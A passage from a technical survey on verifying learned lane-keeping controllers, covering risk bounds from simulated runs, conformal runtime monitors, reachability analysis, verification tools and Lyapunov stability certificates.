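The 2.25 m limit comes from the expert's own errors on this course, and it is generous. In the 3.5 m lane of Ye and colleagues, a car that far out would be 1.5 m over the marking, so a car can pass φ₁ without keeping its lane.

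### The ranking depends on the question

The partial and camera controllers do badly throughout. For the two full-state controllers, the next table gives upper bounds on the risk, each with 99% confidence. Lower values are better.

| | Imitation: VaR₀.₈₅ | VaR₀.₉₅ | Mean | Barrier: VaR₀.₈₅ | VaR₀.₉₅ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | −0.168 | 0.462 | −0.248 | 0.135 | 1.125 | −0.375 |
| φ₂ | −0.168 | 0.462 | −0.254 | −0.944 | −0.794 | −0.810 |
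| φ₃ | −0.584 | −0.324 | −0.652 | −0.157 | 0.063 | −0.297 |
| φ₄ | 0.088 | 0.248 | 0.127 | −0.015 | 0.055 | 0.129 |
| φ₅ | −0.580 | −0.130 | −0.517 | −0.470 | −0.320 | −0.553 |

The imitation controller is better on φ₃ and the barrier controller on φ₂, whichever measure is used. On φ₁ the barrier controller has the better mean but the worse tail. On φ₄ the means are almost equal, but the barrier controller has a clearly better value-at-risk. On φ₅ the imitation controller is better at risk level 0.85 and the barrier controller at 0.95, although both passed every run and so have the same pass rate.

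The pass rates help show when each controller violates φ₁. The barrier controller met φ₂ in every run, so all 137 of its φ₁ violations happened in the first 10 seconds. The imitation controller failed φ₁ and φ₂ in the same 25 runs, so its violations come later, in the turn. Starting with one controller and switching to the other would create a new closed loop, which would need its own runs. The comparison also uses only one trained network of each kind, so the random seed may account for some of the difference.

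A risk figure can allow for simulator error, as a single robustness value can. If every real run stays within 0.1 m of its simulated counterpart, the costs for φ₁ rise by at most 0.1 m, so the imitation controller's VaR₀.₈₅ stays below zero. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues call this possible increase the risk verification gap in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022). They estimate it from runs of both systems for a small racing car and an underwater vehicle.

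### How many runs a bound needs

The bounds on value-at-risk use the observed share $\hat F(\alpha)$ of runs with a cost of at most α, minus a margin:

$$\overline{\mathrm{VaR}}_\beta=\inf\Big\{\alpha : \hat F(\alpha)-\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\ge\beta\Big\}$$

Here N is the number of runs and δ the permitted probability that the bound is wrong. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.051. At β = 0.85, the bound is therefore the 902nd smallest of the 1,000 costs. At β = 0.95, it would have to be a cost that more than 100% of the runs stay below. No such cost exists, so the formula returns infinity. It gives a finite answer only from

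$$N\ge\frac{\ln 200}{2\times 0.05^2}\approx 1{,}060$$

runs. Yet Lindemann and colleagues list finite figures at 0.95 for every controller. If those are the largest costs in each sample, they are valid bounds anyway, for a reason given by Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*.

The argument is the one behind the 59-run test of a finished map. N independent runs all miss the worst share ε of outcomes with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, so the largest cost seen is at least the value-at-risk with confidence γ once

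$$N\ge\frac{\ln(1-\gamma)}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)},$$

where ε = 0.05 corresponds to β = 0.95. For 99% confidence this takes 90 runs instead of 1,060. At β = 0.99 it takes 459 instead of about 26,500. The first formula is so much more expensive partly because it holds for all risk levels at once.

A bound based on the single worst run varies widely from one batch of runs to the next, though. Akella and colleagues tested their bound on three simulated robots that had to reach their goals without colliding. The first batch of 500 runs gave a lower bound of 0.01 on the robustness value. When they repeated the procedure 50 times, every bound was valid, but the lowest was −2.26.

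With 1,000 runs, a bound on VaR₀.₉₅ need not depend on the worst run. The full imitation controller failed φ₁ 25 times, and an exact binomial calculation puts its failure rate below 4% with 99% confidence. Its VaR₀.₉₅ is therefore at most zero, while the listed bound is 0.46 m. The same calculation gives a VaR₀.₉₅ of at most zero for imitation on φ₂ and barrier on φ₃ and φ₄, which also have positive listed bounds. An engineer who treated a positive listed bound as a failure would have rejected controllers that the data support at the 95% level.

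Conditional value-at-risk is harder to bound, because a rare run can be arbitrarily bad. Lindemann and colleagues limit each cost to the range from a = −2.25 to b = 1.25 and use

$$\overline{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\beta=\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\beta+\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{N(1-\beta)}}\,(b-a),$$

where the first term on the right is the estimate from the sample. At β = 0.85, the second term alone is 1.53 m. All four resulting bounds for φ₁ lie between 1.44 and 2.78 m, above the largest cost that the limit allows, so they say nothing. Lindemann and colleagues concede that the bounds are very conservative and drop the measure after φ₁. Subtracting the margin recovers the estimates, which are informative: −0.09 m for the full imitation controller and 0.29 m for the full barrier controller. Shrinking the margin to 10 cm would take about 233,000 runs. CARLA runs in real time, so at a minute per run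 that is more than five months of driving.

*Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (2022) combines the largest observed value with a known upper limit, for a related tail measure called entropic value-at-risk. The same idea works here. If the largest cost in 1,000 runs is 0.46 m, then with 99% confidence at most 0.46% of runs are worse, and none costs more than 1.25 m. CVaR₀.₈₅ is then at most

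$$0.46+\frac{0.0046\times(1.25-0.46)}{0.15}\approx 0.48\ \text{m},$$

about a metre below the bound from the general formula.

### What one risk figure hides

Like a safe label, a risk figure doesn't show where the failures lie. The 25 failures of the full imitation controller may come from noise that causes a failure in one run out of 40, wherever the car starts. Or they may all come from one patch of starting states, as small as 0.2 m by 0.2 radian, in which the controller fails every time. Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk can be identical in the two cases.

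Akella and colleagues bound only the volume of starting states from which the controller fails, with each state weighted by its probability of failure if there is noise. A driver who switches the system on mid-swerve may start it in one of these states far more often than uniform sampling would suggest.

Rerunning each of the 25 starts 20 times with fresh noise would distinguish between the two explanations. Most of those 500 runs would pass if the first is correct, and nearly all would fail if the second is.

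A single figure can also make a controller look worse than it is. About 22% of the DQN lane keeper's starts fall in regions labelled unsafe for φ_settle. If most of these starts actually fail, VaR₀.₉₅ over the whole initial region is positive, even though the controller settles in time from most of that region.

### Risk bounds against conformal intervals

One remedy is to compute the risk separately for each region of a map. Qin and colleagues did this for an F-16 pull-up manoeuvre and compared the results with conformal intervals at the same 95% level. With 100 or more simulations per region, value-at-risk gave a lower robustness value than the conformal interval in roughly a quarter of the regions, and conditional value-at-risk did so in roughly a third. A conformal interval therefore does not bound tail risk. The safety labels differed in at most 2.5% of the regions, because a lower bound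 can change a lot without crossing zero.

Qin and colleagues report a maximum disagreement of less than 5%, but their own tables show higher rates for small samples. When they compared upper bounds with 50 simulations per region, the labels differed in 26% of regions for conditional value-at-risk and 28% for value-at-risk. With five simulations, the value-at-risk labels differed in five of seven regions.

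The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Qin and colleagues estimate value-at-risk as a plain percentile of the sample, with no margin for the sample's limited size, whereas the conformal interval includes one. But the percentile comes directly from the simulated runs, so it isn't affected by a surrogate's errors. They recommend a closer look at regions where the two methods disagree. This seems right, since a surrogate that has smoothed over a few failing starts would produce this kind of disagreement.

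### Predicting the verdict during a drive

All these figures describe runs in general, but a car on the road is in the middle of one particular run. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, returned to CARLA with an imitation controller and a barrier controller, presumably the two full-state ones. They recorded 1,000 runs of each and built a monitor that predicts, partway through the turn, whether the car will meet φ₂ or φ₄:

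1. A recurrent neural network, trained on 700 runs, predicts the rest of e1 and e2 from the run so far.
2. The monitor computes the robustness value of the observed and predicted parts together.
3. For 200 calibration runs, it subtracts the true robustness value from the predicted one. The 191st smallest difference becomes the margin C.
4. If the predicted value for a new run exceeds C, the monitor clears the run.

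The differences are signed, so only optimistic predictions enlarge the margin. The same network works for both formulas because it predicts the car's motion rather than the verdict.

The last 100 runs served as a test. The final column below is only a rough guide to how many of them failed, because it is based on the pass rates from the 2022 study.

| | Margin held | Failing runs cleared | Failures to expect |
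|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, φ₂ | 95 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Barrier, φ₂ | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation, φ₄ | 98 | 1 | 30 |
| Barrier, φ₄ | 92 | 2 | 2 or 3 |

The margin held about as often as the 95% target requires, and a result of 92 out of 100 could fall short by chance. The monitor seems much less consistent as a warning system. On φ₄, it apparently missed one failure in about 30 for the imitation controller, which would be very good, but it may have missed most failures for the barrier controller.

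The guarantee limits wrongly cleared runs to 5% of all runs, so if a controller fails in fewer than 5% of them, a monitor that clears every run satisfies it. A monitor that never clears a run also satisfies it, because it makes no wrong clearances. An engineer therefore also needs to know the share of failing runs that the monitor catches and the share of good runs that it refuses to clear.

A second version of the method puts a margin around the predicted state at each future time step, then finds the worst case within those margins. It is more cautious, but it can identify which part of the formula may be violated. It also divides the permitted 5% among all the predicted steps, so a prediction 200 steps ahead needs at least 3,999 calibration runs. The researchers used it on an F-16 model with 5,680 calibration runs, but not in CARLA, where they had 200.

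Both versions assume that the current drive comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A wet road or a worn tyre would break that assumption. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) also uses the difference between predicted and true robustness values, but enlarges the margin to allow for a shift between the two distributions. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the margin during operation based on how often recent predictions were wrong. Because this adjustment follows some wrong predictions, it may come too late to prevent the car from leaving its lane.

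## Proving a requirement for every start with reachable sets

Simulation always leaves some starting states untested, however many runs an engineer does. Reachability analysis covers a whole box of starting states at once by computing the states that the closed loop can reach from it. If all of those states meet the requirement, this proves, without any probabilistic qualification, that the model meets the requirement from every start in the box.

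### One step by hand

Take a car at 10 m/s with a wheelbase of 2.5 m, and a controller that updates the steering angle u every 0.1 s. On a straight road, the linear kinematic model gives roughly

$$e_1' = e_1 + e_2,\qquad e_2' = e_2 + 0.4\,u,\qquad u = -0.3\,e_1 - e_2,$$

where a prime marks the value one step later. The steering rule is linear to keep the arithmetic short; in a learned lane keeper, a network replaces it. The starting box is |e1| ≤ 0.3 m and |e2| ≤ 0.2 radian, the region in which Fan and colleagues tested the DQN.

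After one step, e1 is at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 m in size. For e2, a program could bound the steering first. The angle u is at most 0.09 + 0.2 = 0.29 radian, so e2 is at most 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.29 = 0.316. By this bound the yaw error may have grown by more than half. But the bound pairs a car whose nose points fully left with steering that turns it further left, which this controller never does. Substituting the steering rule into the second equation keeps the dependence between the two:

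$$e_2' = 0.6\,e_2 - 0.12\,e_1,\qquad |e_2'|\le 0.12+0.036 = 0.156 .$$

Both bounds are sound, meaning no reachable state lies outside them, but the second is half the size. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one of the main network verifiers, describes the general procedure. The procedure treats the controller and the car as a single function, bounds that function over the current set, and uses the result as the input to the next step.

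### Why the sets grow

The calculation must also keep the dependence between steps. After the first step, e1 and e2 are linked because both came from the same start. A program that stores only separate limits for e1 and e2 loses that link at every step. The table gives the largest |e1| in metres for three methods of calculation.

| | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 20 steps (2 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
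| Steering bounded separately | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.32 | 3,900 |
| Dependence kept within each step only | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 18 |
| All dependence kept | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.027 |

The true set shrinks by about 15% per step in the long run, while the set in the middle row grows by 20% per step. Over the 150 steps of a 15-second run, 20% growth multiplies the width by about 750 billion. Engineers call this growth the wrapping effect. Smaller starting boxes don't prevent it. A box a tenth as wide in each direction still gives a set that extends 1.8 m either side of its centre after 2 seconds.

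In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) computed the states from which a simulated rover with a network controller might hit an obstacle, once with a set-based tool and once on a fine grid. The set-based result had 1.9 to 3.2 times the volume of the grid result, and the ratio grew with the time horizon.

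A network adds further error because a program can usually only bound its output. Suppose the program keeps every dependence but knows the steering angle only to within ±ε at each step. In the example, these errors add up to at most 5.2ε metres in e1. A lane bound of 0.75 m leaves a margin of 0.17 m above the true maximum of 0.58 m, so the proof still works with ε at 1.8°. With the 2.5 cm settling band, an ε of 0.27° uses up the whole band, even for a car that starts exactly on the line. A tight settling band is therefore much harder to prove than a lane bound. Timing adds to the difference, because the car comes closest to the lane bound at 0.2 seconds, when little error has built up, whereas the settling band has to hold from 2 seconds to the end.

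### From sets to a verdict

φ_settle is an "always" requirement, so it holds for the whole box if every reachable set from 2 to 15 seconds lies inside the 2.5 cm band, including the sets between steering updates. If any set lies entirely outside the band, every start in the box fails. A set that lies partly outside leaves the box undecided, unless the set is known to be exact. The overshoot formula depends on which side the car starts from, so the engineer splits the region at e1 = 0 and checks an "always" formula on each half.

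In the example, the exact set reaches 2.8 cm at 2.1 seconds, so some starts violate φ_settle. They fill two triangles, 1.4% of the region in total, at the corners where e1 and e2 are both extreme and have the same sign. A single verdict for the whole region would be "violated", even though nearly all of it passes. If the engineer divides the region into 100 equal cells, exact sets prove the requirement for 96 of them. The other four contain both passing and failing starts, and dividing them again shrinks the uncertain area. The result resembles the map that Fan and colleagues drew with conformal inference, except that a proved cell contains no failing starts.

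"Eventually" needs more care, because different starts may succeed at different times. Let the requirement be that the car comes within 6 cm of the line at some step in the first 0.9 seconds. A car that starts at e1 = 0.3 m, parallel to the lane, is that close from 0.6 to 0.8 seconds. If it starts with its nose turned 0.2 radian towards the line, it is that close at 0.2 seconds, then overshoots and stays outside until after the deadline. Both runs pass, but at no step are both cars within 6 cm. A program that waits for the whole set to enter the band therefore never proves the formula. In terms of the robustness value ρ of the condition inside "eventually", for a start x and a time t,

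$$\max_t\,\min_x\,\rho(x,t)\;\le\;\min_x\,\max_t\,\rho(x,t),$$

and the program has computed the left side when the requirement is about the right. Smaller cells help, since each can have its own moment of success. *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites methods that check STL formulas through reachability, one of them for linear systems and another, with four truth values instead of two, for systems that switch between modes.

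### How programs store a set

The way to keep dependence is to write each state as a function of the start. A zonotope does this with a centre and a list of directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. In the example, the starting box is e1 = 0.3β₁ and e2 = 0.2β₂. After one step it becomes

$$e_1 = 0.3\beta_1 + 0.2\beta_2,\qquad e_2 = -0.036\,\beta_1 + 0.12\,\beta_2 .$$

The shared coefficients record how e1 and e2 are linked, so a linear loop causes no wrapping. The error comes from the network. When a ReLU unit's input x lies between −1 and 1, its output has a bend at zero that a zonotope can't represent exactly. The program therefore replaces the output with 0.5x + 0.25 plus a new term of up to ±0.25, which covers the true output but also many values the unit can't produce.

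A star set is similar, but linear inequalities restrict its coefficients. A program can therefore cut it exactly at the bend and follow the two parts separately. The cut introduces no error, but every undecided unit may double the number of sets.

| Representation | What the program stores | Main weakness | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | A lower and an upper limit for each variable | Forgets all links between variables | immrax (one of its two methods) |
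| Zonotope | A centre and directions with free coefficients | Adds error at every undecided ReLU unit | JuliaReach, for the network |
| Polynomial zonotope | The same, with products of coefficients, so the set can curve | More terms to carry and simplify | CORA |
| Star set | Directions with coefficients limited by inequalities | The number of sets can explode if exact | NNV |
| Taylor model | A polynomial in the starting state and an error interval | The error interval can grow over time | JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach, for the vehicle |
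| Linear bounds | A linear function below the network's output and another above it | Loose when the input set is wide | CROWN-Reach and immrax, for the network |

The tools take part in a yearly competition. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five of them, including NNV, which did not take part in 2026.

Lin and colleagues avoid these representations by using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. This method puts a grid over the states and works backwards from the forbidden zone, computing how close the worst run from each grid point comes to that zone. One calculation then shows whether each start on the grid meets the requirement. However, each added state variable multiplies the number of grid points, and the grid spacing has to be smaller than the tolerance being checked.

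### The formula as part of the network

Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, turn the STL formula itself into a ReLU network. The robustness value consists only of minima and maxima, and ReLU units can compute both exactly:

$$\min(x,y)=\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{R}(x+y)-\mathrm{R}(-x-y)-\mathrm{R}(x-y)-\mathrm{R}(y-x)\big],$$

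where R is the ReLU function. The first two terms add up to x + y, and the last two subtract the distance between x and y. For a maximum, the last two signs change.

At 0.1-second steps, φ_settle compares 131 values of e1 with an upper and a lower limit, which gives 262 numbers. A network that takes minima in pairs reduces them to one number in nine rounds. Hashemi and colleagues attach this network to the end of a chain of copies of the controller and the car model, one for each time step. The combined network takes a starting state and outputs the robustness value of its run. If the smallest possible output over the box of starting states is positive, the requirement holds for every start. The approach also handles "eventually" correctly, because it takes the maximum over time separately for each start.

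They compared exact and approximate star sets on several systems. The first two requirements below are that the system reaches a target region while avoiding other regions, and the third is for adaptive cruise control.

| | Exact: robustness range | Time | Approximate: robustness range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | 1,167 s | −0.0319 to 0.0256 | 35 s |
| Three state variables | 0.00576 to 0.00581 | 1,903 s | −0.0308 to 0.0136 | 43 s |
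| Cruise control | 15.9 to 38.5 | 260 s | 11.7 to 41.7 | 24 s |

The approximate method proves only the cruise-control requirement, which holds by a very large margin. For the other two requirements, its lower limit on the robustness value is about 0.04 too low. An error of that size would make φ_settle impossible to prove, because its robustness value can never exceed 0.025.

Of the cases Hashemi and colleagues tested, the one closest to a settling requirement is a linear system with two state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 30 units. The formula requires the state to stay in six nested regions in turn, from largest to smallest, and to be in the smallest from step 44 to step 60. They divided the starting region into 25 cells and proved the formula for all of them. Each cell took between 6 seconds and 53 minutes, and all 25 took about 4.3 hours in total. A lane keeper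 in the kinematic model also has two state variables, but a 15-second run has 150 steps, compared with 60 in this formula.

Exact star sets require a car model that is linear or itself a ReLU network. For the nonlinear systems in the table, Hashemi and colleagues trained a network to imitate the equations, so the proofs apply to that network rather than to the equations. Their other method, for smooth networks, computes the robustness value at the corners of a cell and an upper limit on how fast that value can change as the start changes. If the value can't fall to zero within the cell, the cell passes. Otherwise, the program splits it into smaller cells. For general nonlinear equations, the limit on the rate of change was too loose to give a conclusive result.

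*STLmc*, by Yu, Lee and Bae, uses an SMT solver (a program that decides whether logical conditions have a solution) instead of reachable sets. It writes the system's equations and a violation of the STL formula as one logical condition, and the solver looks for a run that meets it. The search covers all runs with a robustness value at or below a threshold ε, so it also finds runs that satisfy the formula too narrowly. If no such run exists, the formula holds with a margin above ε for all runs up to a chosen duration and number of mode changes.

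Yu and colleagues illustrate this with two thermostats that switch heaters on and off. A lane keeper would be a much larger problem. If each steering update counts as a mode change, a 15-second run at ten updates per second has about 150 mode changes, and each depends on a whole neural network.

### Steering angles from a list

A DQN picks one of 31 whole-degree steering angles, so wherever all states in a set lead to the same choice, the angle is known exactly and ε is zero. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach for an aircraft collision-avoidance system that chooses among nine instructions. At each step, CROWN-Reach bounds the nine scores and checks that the same instruction is chosen for every state in the set.

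That check can't succeed for long in a lane keeper. On MathWorks' gentle bend, the DQN has to alternate between steering angles, so a set of settled states will keep straddling the boundary between two choices. The program can then allow any angle between the two, which introduces an error of half a degree either way. In the worked example, this adds up to 4.6 cm, nearly twice the settling band. Alternatively, the program can split the set at the boundary and follow the pieces separately, which is exact but may double the number of pieces at every step. Merging pieces limits their number but reintroduces some of the error.

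Hashemi and colleagues' method of limiting how fast the robustness value changes doesn't work for the DQN either, because the DQN's value can jump. A requirement is therefore easier to prove for a controller with continuous steering, even if its network is larger.

### What the 2026 competition proved

Sasaki and colleagues report on four tools and 12 benchmarks, none of them lane keeping. The benchmark closest to a steering task is a simple car that must reach a small target area within 10 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each proved this in 7 to 11 seconds of computation. But the starting positions span only 5 cm in each direction, and the headings only 0.01 radian. Covering the region that Fan and colleagues used for the DQN would take 480 boxes of 5 cm by 0.01 radian.

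One benchmark has a true settling requirement. A network balances a pole on a cart, and from 8 to 10 seconds the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. Only CORA proved it, in 227 seconds, after shrinking each side of the starting box to 40% of its original length. With four state variables, that leaves 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the proof is hard because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds and errors accumulate each time.

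φ_settle looks less demanding. It covers 150 steps instead of 500, and its band is 8% of the largest starting offset instead of 1%. The DQN, with 48 ReLU units, is also far smaller than the competition's networks, which have up to a thousand neurons. So for a small network with continuous steering, current tools may be able to prove settling from at least part of the region.

The way a controller is trained can affect verification as much as the choice of tool. Sasaki and colleagues compare two controllers for a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, one trained on single states and the other on sets of states. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the second.

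Whether a requirement holds can also depend on how the controller's timing is modeled. One requirement, which has the same form as φ_settle, is that a pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second. Three tools proved it for a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds and holds its output in between. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and the requirement fails in that model. An engineer who verifies a lane keeper therefore has to model its actual update rate.

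### Proofs for lane keeping

Quan, Kim and Chung come closest to a proof for a learned lane keeper in *RNN Controller for Lane-Keeping Systems with Robustness and Safety Verification* (2023). They trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to imitate an MPC at 70 to 100 km/h. The MPC had access to the future speed during training, but the network runs without it. The car model is kinematic and allows for uncertain speed.

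Their reachable set is an ellipsoid. Each tanh unit in the network has an output between two straight lines through the origin, and the analysis uses only that fact. An optimizer then finds an ellipsoid whose size σ follows

$$\sigma_{k+1} = 0.81\,\sigma_k + \|d_{\max}\|^2 + \|r_k\|^2,\qquad |e_L|\le\sqrt{\sigma_k/p}.$$

Here e_L is the lateral error at a point ahead of the car, d_max is the largest disturbance (0.01 in each of two components), r_k describes the road at step k, and p is a number from the optimization. On a straight road, σ falls towards 0.0002/0.19, or about 0.001, whatever its starting value. On a test road with curves that were not in the training data, the actual error stayed within the bound.

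This result doesn't establish overshoot or settling time. Quan and colleagues plot the bound but state neither p nor a value in metres, so the bound can't be compared with a 2.5 cm band. The bound also depends on the road input at each step, so the program updates it during the drive instead of proving it for all roads beforehand. The printed conditions require two weighting matrices to be positive definite, which is probably a notation error. One diagonal block of the main inequality is then always positive, so the inequality can never hold. The derivation of the error bound needs only symmetric matrices.

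Lin and colleagues verify a controller for a similar task, keeping an aircraft near a runway's centreline as it taxis at 5 m/s. A network estimates the lateral deviation and the yaw error from camera images, but the steering rule is an ordinary formula with two gains. If the aircraft starts on the centreline and the network's errors stay within limits that cover 99.68% of those seen in testing, the aircraft provably stays within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds. With limits that cover 99.7%, the same controller fails, though other gains pass. The grid points are 22 cm apart across the runway, which is fine for a 10 m limit but far too coarse for a 2.5 cm band.

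*Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) also has a lane-keeping example. In it, a neural network models the car and an MPC steers it, as in the study by Ye and colleagues. As of December 2026, no published proof appears to cover the overshoot and settling time of a learned lane keeper.

### Repairing a controller that fails

A failed proof at least locates the problem, since the first set to touch the forbidden zone shows when and where a violation may occur. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use this to repair the controller. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into rectangular cells and apply one fixed action in each:

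1. Compute reachable sets forward, cutting them at the cell borders, until one may enter the forbidden zone.
2. Search for other actions that would keep that set safe.
3. If there are none, go back one step and search again, now for a safe sequence one step longer.
4. Collect the successful alternatives and have a solver choose one action for every cell, so that all the repairs work together and as little as possible changes.
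5. Resume the forward computation from the earliest step that the repair affects.

Working backwards from a violation matters because the harmful action may come well before it. ReachECO also records hopeless states, from which no available action avoids a violation.

Kresse and colleagues tested the method on cruise control, spacecraft docking and a small car that has to avoid an obstacle. The car's controller had no unsafe run in 1,000 simulations, but its reachable sets touched the forbidden zone after three steps, so the method could not prove it safe. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, and the repaired version has a proof. Simulated runs hardly ever visit some of the repaired regions, so the danger there may have been real but rare, or it may have come from overestimating the reachable sets.

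ReachECO changes the controller only locally, unlike the retraining methods discussed earlier. In the cruise-control test, with the hopeless states known in advance, it changed the controller's action in about 8% of cases, while a loop of verification and retraining changed it in 97%. All five repaired cruise controllers were proved safe for all future time because their reachable sets stopped growing.

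Kresse and colleagues did not test a lane keeper, and their repairs address forbidden states rather than deadlines. Adding a clock as a state variable would turn φ_settle into a rule about forbidden states, since any state more than 2.5 cm from the line would be forbidden once the clock passed 2 seconds. The DQN already steers from a fixed list of angles, but the regions where it chooses each angle aren't rectangular, so an engineer would first have to train a controller that ReachECO can repair.

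## Stability certificates, regions of attraction and invariant sets

A stability certificate proves that, from every starting state in some region, the car converges to the lane centre and never leaves the region. This holds for all future time, whereas a proof by reachable sets covers only the time span computed, such as 15 seconds. But convergence is weaker than settling within 2 seconds, and deriving a settling time from it can lose much precision.

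### A quantity that only falls

The proof needs a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every run. For the controller behind the earlier worked response (15 m/s, damping ratio 0.6, natural frequency 2.5 per second), one such function is

$$V = e_1^2 + (0.75\,e_1 + 7.5\,e_2)^2 .$$

In the linear car model, V decreases at a rate of exactly 3V, so it loses 95% of its value every second. Since e1² never exceeds V, the lateral deviation e1 also converges to zero.

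The states with V at or below some number c form an ellipse, called a level set. A run that starts inside it can't leave, because V would have to rise. With a linear loop, this holds for every c. With a neural network, a program can usually confirm that V falls only for states in a bounded region, so the argument holds only for level sets entirely inside that region. The largest such level set is a safe estimate of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the car converges.

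Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, show what goes wrong without the level set. In their example, the state x doubles at every step, so the system is unstable. The function V = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5 still decreases at every step that starts within half a unit of zero, because V peaks at zero and the state moves away from it. No level set of V lies within the checked region, so the decrease does not prove stability.

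The target must also be an equilibrium of the closed loop. Under Tatari's SAC network, the car settled about 4 mm from the line, so no certificate can show that it converges to the line. On MathWorks' bend, the DQN has to keep switching between whole-degree steering angles and never settles, so at most, one could prove that the car ends up in a small set around the line.

A controller certified on a straight road may still miss the target in a bend. The controller above steers only in response to errors, so it can hold the constant steering angle that a bend needs only while an error remains. In the kinematic model, the car settles 3.6 cm off the line in a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, outside the 2.5 cm band, unless the controller adds the angle for the bend separately.

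### Replacing each unit by a pair of lines

For a network, the difficulty is to show that V falls for every state at once. Quadratic constraints do this by replacing each unit in the network with a bound on what it can output. For a tanh unit with input v and output w, the output lies between two lines through the origin:

$$(w - s\,v)(v - w)\ge 0 .$$

The upper line has slope 1. The slope s of the lower line depends on how large the input v can get. If v is unbounded, s is 0. If v stays within ±0.6, s is 0.90, so the unit is almost linear. If v stays within ±1.4, s is 0.63.

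Now let V = xᵀPx, where x is the state and P a matrix, and let x⁺ be the state one step later. The program looks for P and for non-negative multipliers mᵢ, one per unit, such that

$$V(x^+) - V(x) + \sum_i m_i\,(w_i - s_i v_i)(v_i - w_i) < 0$$

for all values of x and w other than zero. For the outputs that the network really produces, every term in the sum is zero or positive, so V has to fall. With a linear car model and fixed weights, the condition is linear in P and the multipliers. A semidefinite program, a type of optimization over matrices for which good solvers exist, can then find them. A second condition keeps the level set V ≤ 1 small enough that the inputs to the first layer stay within the assumed range.

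Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, apply this to a car at 28 m/s, about 100 km/h. The controller has two layers of 32 tanh units and was trained with reinforcement learning. The state is e1, e2 and their rates of change. The analysis covers a straight road, with a steering limit of 30° and a steering actuator error of up to 10%.

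They ran it first with only the pairs of lines, then again with added constraints that link a unit's outputs at successive steps. These constraints capture how steep the unit can be between two inputs.

| | Lines only | With links between steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of P (smaller is better) | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Determinant of P⁻¹ (larger is better) | 320,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Largest input range that still gives a certificate | ±0.67 | ±1.4 |

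The volume of the certified set is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so the second set is about 1.9 times as large as the first. Yin and colleagues incorrectly describe the volume as proportional to the determinant itself, which would give a ratio of 3.4.

The trace limits the entry of P for e1 to at most 2.9, so a car parallel to the lane is guaranteed to converge from at least 0.58 m to either side. The guarantee is much smaller for a car with a yaw error, because the state includes sideways speed, and at 28 m/s a yaw error of 0.1 radian produces a sideways speed of 2.8 m/s. For a car with no lateral offset, the trace guarantees convergence only up to a yaw error of about 0.02 radian. The certified set may well extend further, since the product of its four half-widths is about 1,050, but the trace and the determinant don't show in which directions.

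For a pendulum, they also plot simulated runs from inside and outside the certified ellipse. They give no such plot for the car, where it would have been useful because certificates and simulations limit the region of attraction from opposite sides. Every certified start converges, and any start from which the simulated car diverges lies outside every valid certificate. The gap between the certified starts and the diverging ones shows how much of the region the certificate may miss.

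### Certificates during training

In *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020) build the certificate into training. A network with two layers of 10 tanh units learns to copy an MPC lane keeper, and the training objective also rewards a large certified region. The condition above becomes intractable because training must find both the weights and P. They rewrite the network to make the combined condition convex, then alternate between fitting the weights to the MPC and solving for the certificate.

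A larger weight on the region raised the determinant from 543 to 663, though the volume again grew by less, about 10%. The larger weight also made the network copy the MPC less closely. Simulating 500 steps took 0.011 to 0.012 seconds with the network and 0.38 seconds with the MPC. The paper's plot shows both certified ellipses over the MPC's region of attraction, which helps in judging their size, but the MPC is a different controller from the network.

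The alternation stopped after 20 rounds, when the trained and certified weights still differed by 0.14 in one experiment and 0.08 in the other. Strictly, the certificate therefore applies to a network with slightly different weights from the trained one. To certify the trained network itself, an engineer can fix its weights and run the earlier analysis once more.

Vu and colleagues also train lane keepers with a certificate in the loop. Their training has three parts that go beyond ordinary imitation:

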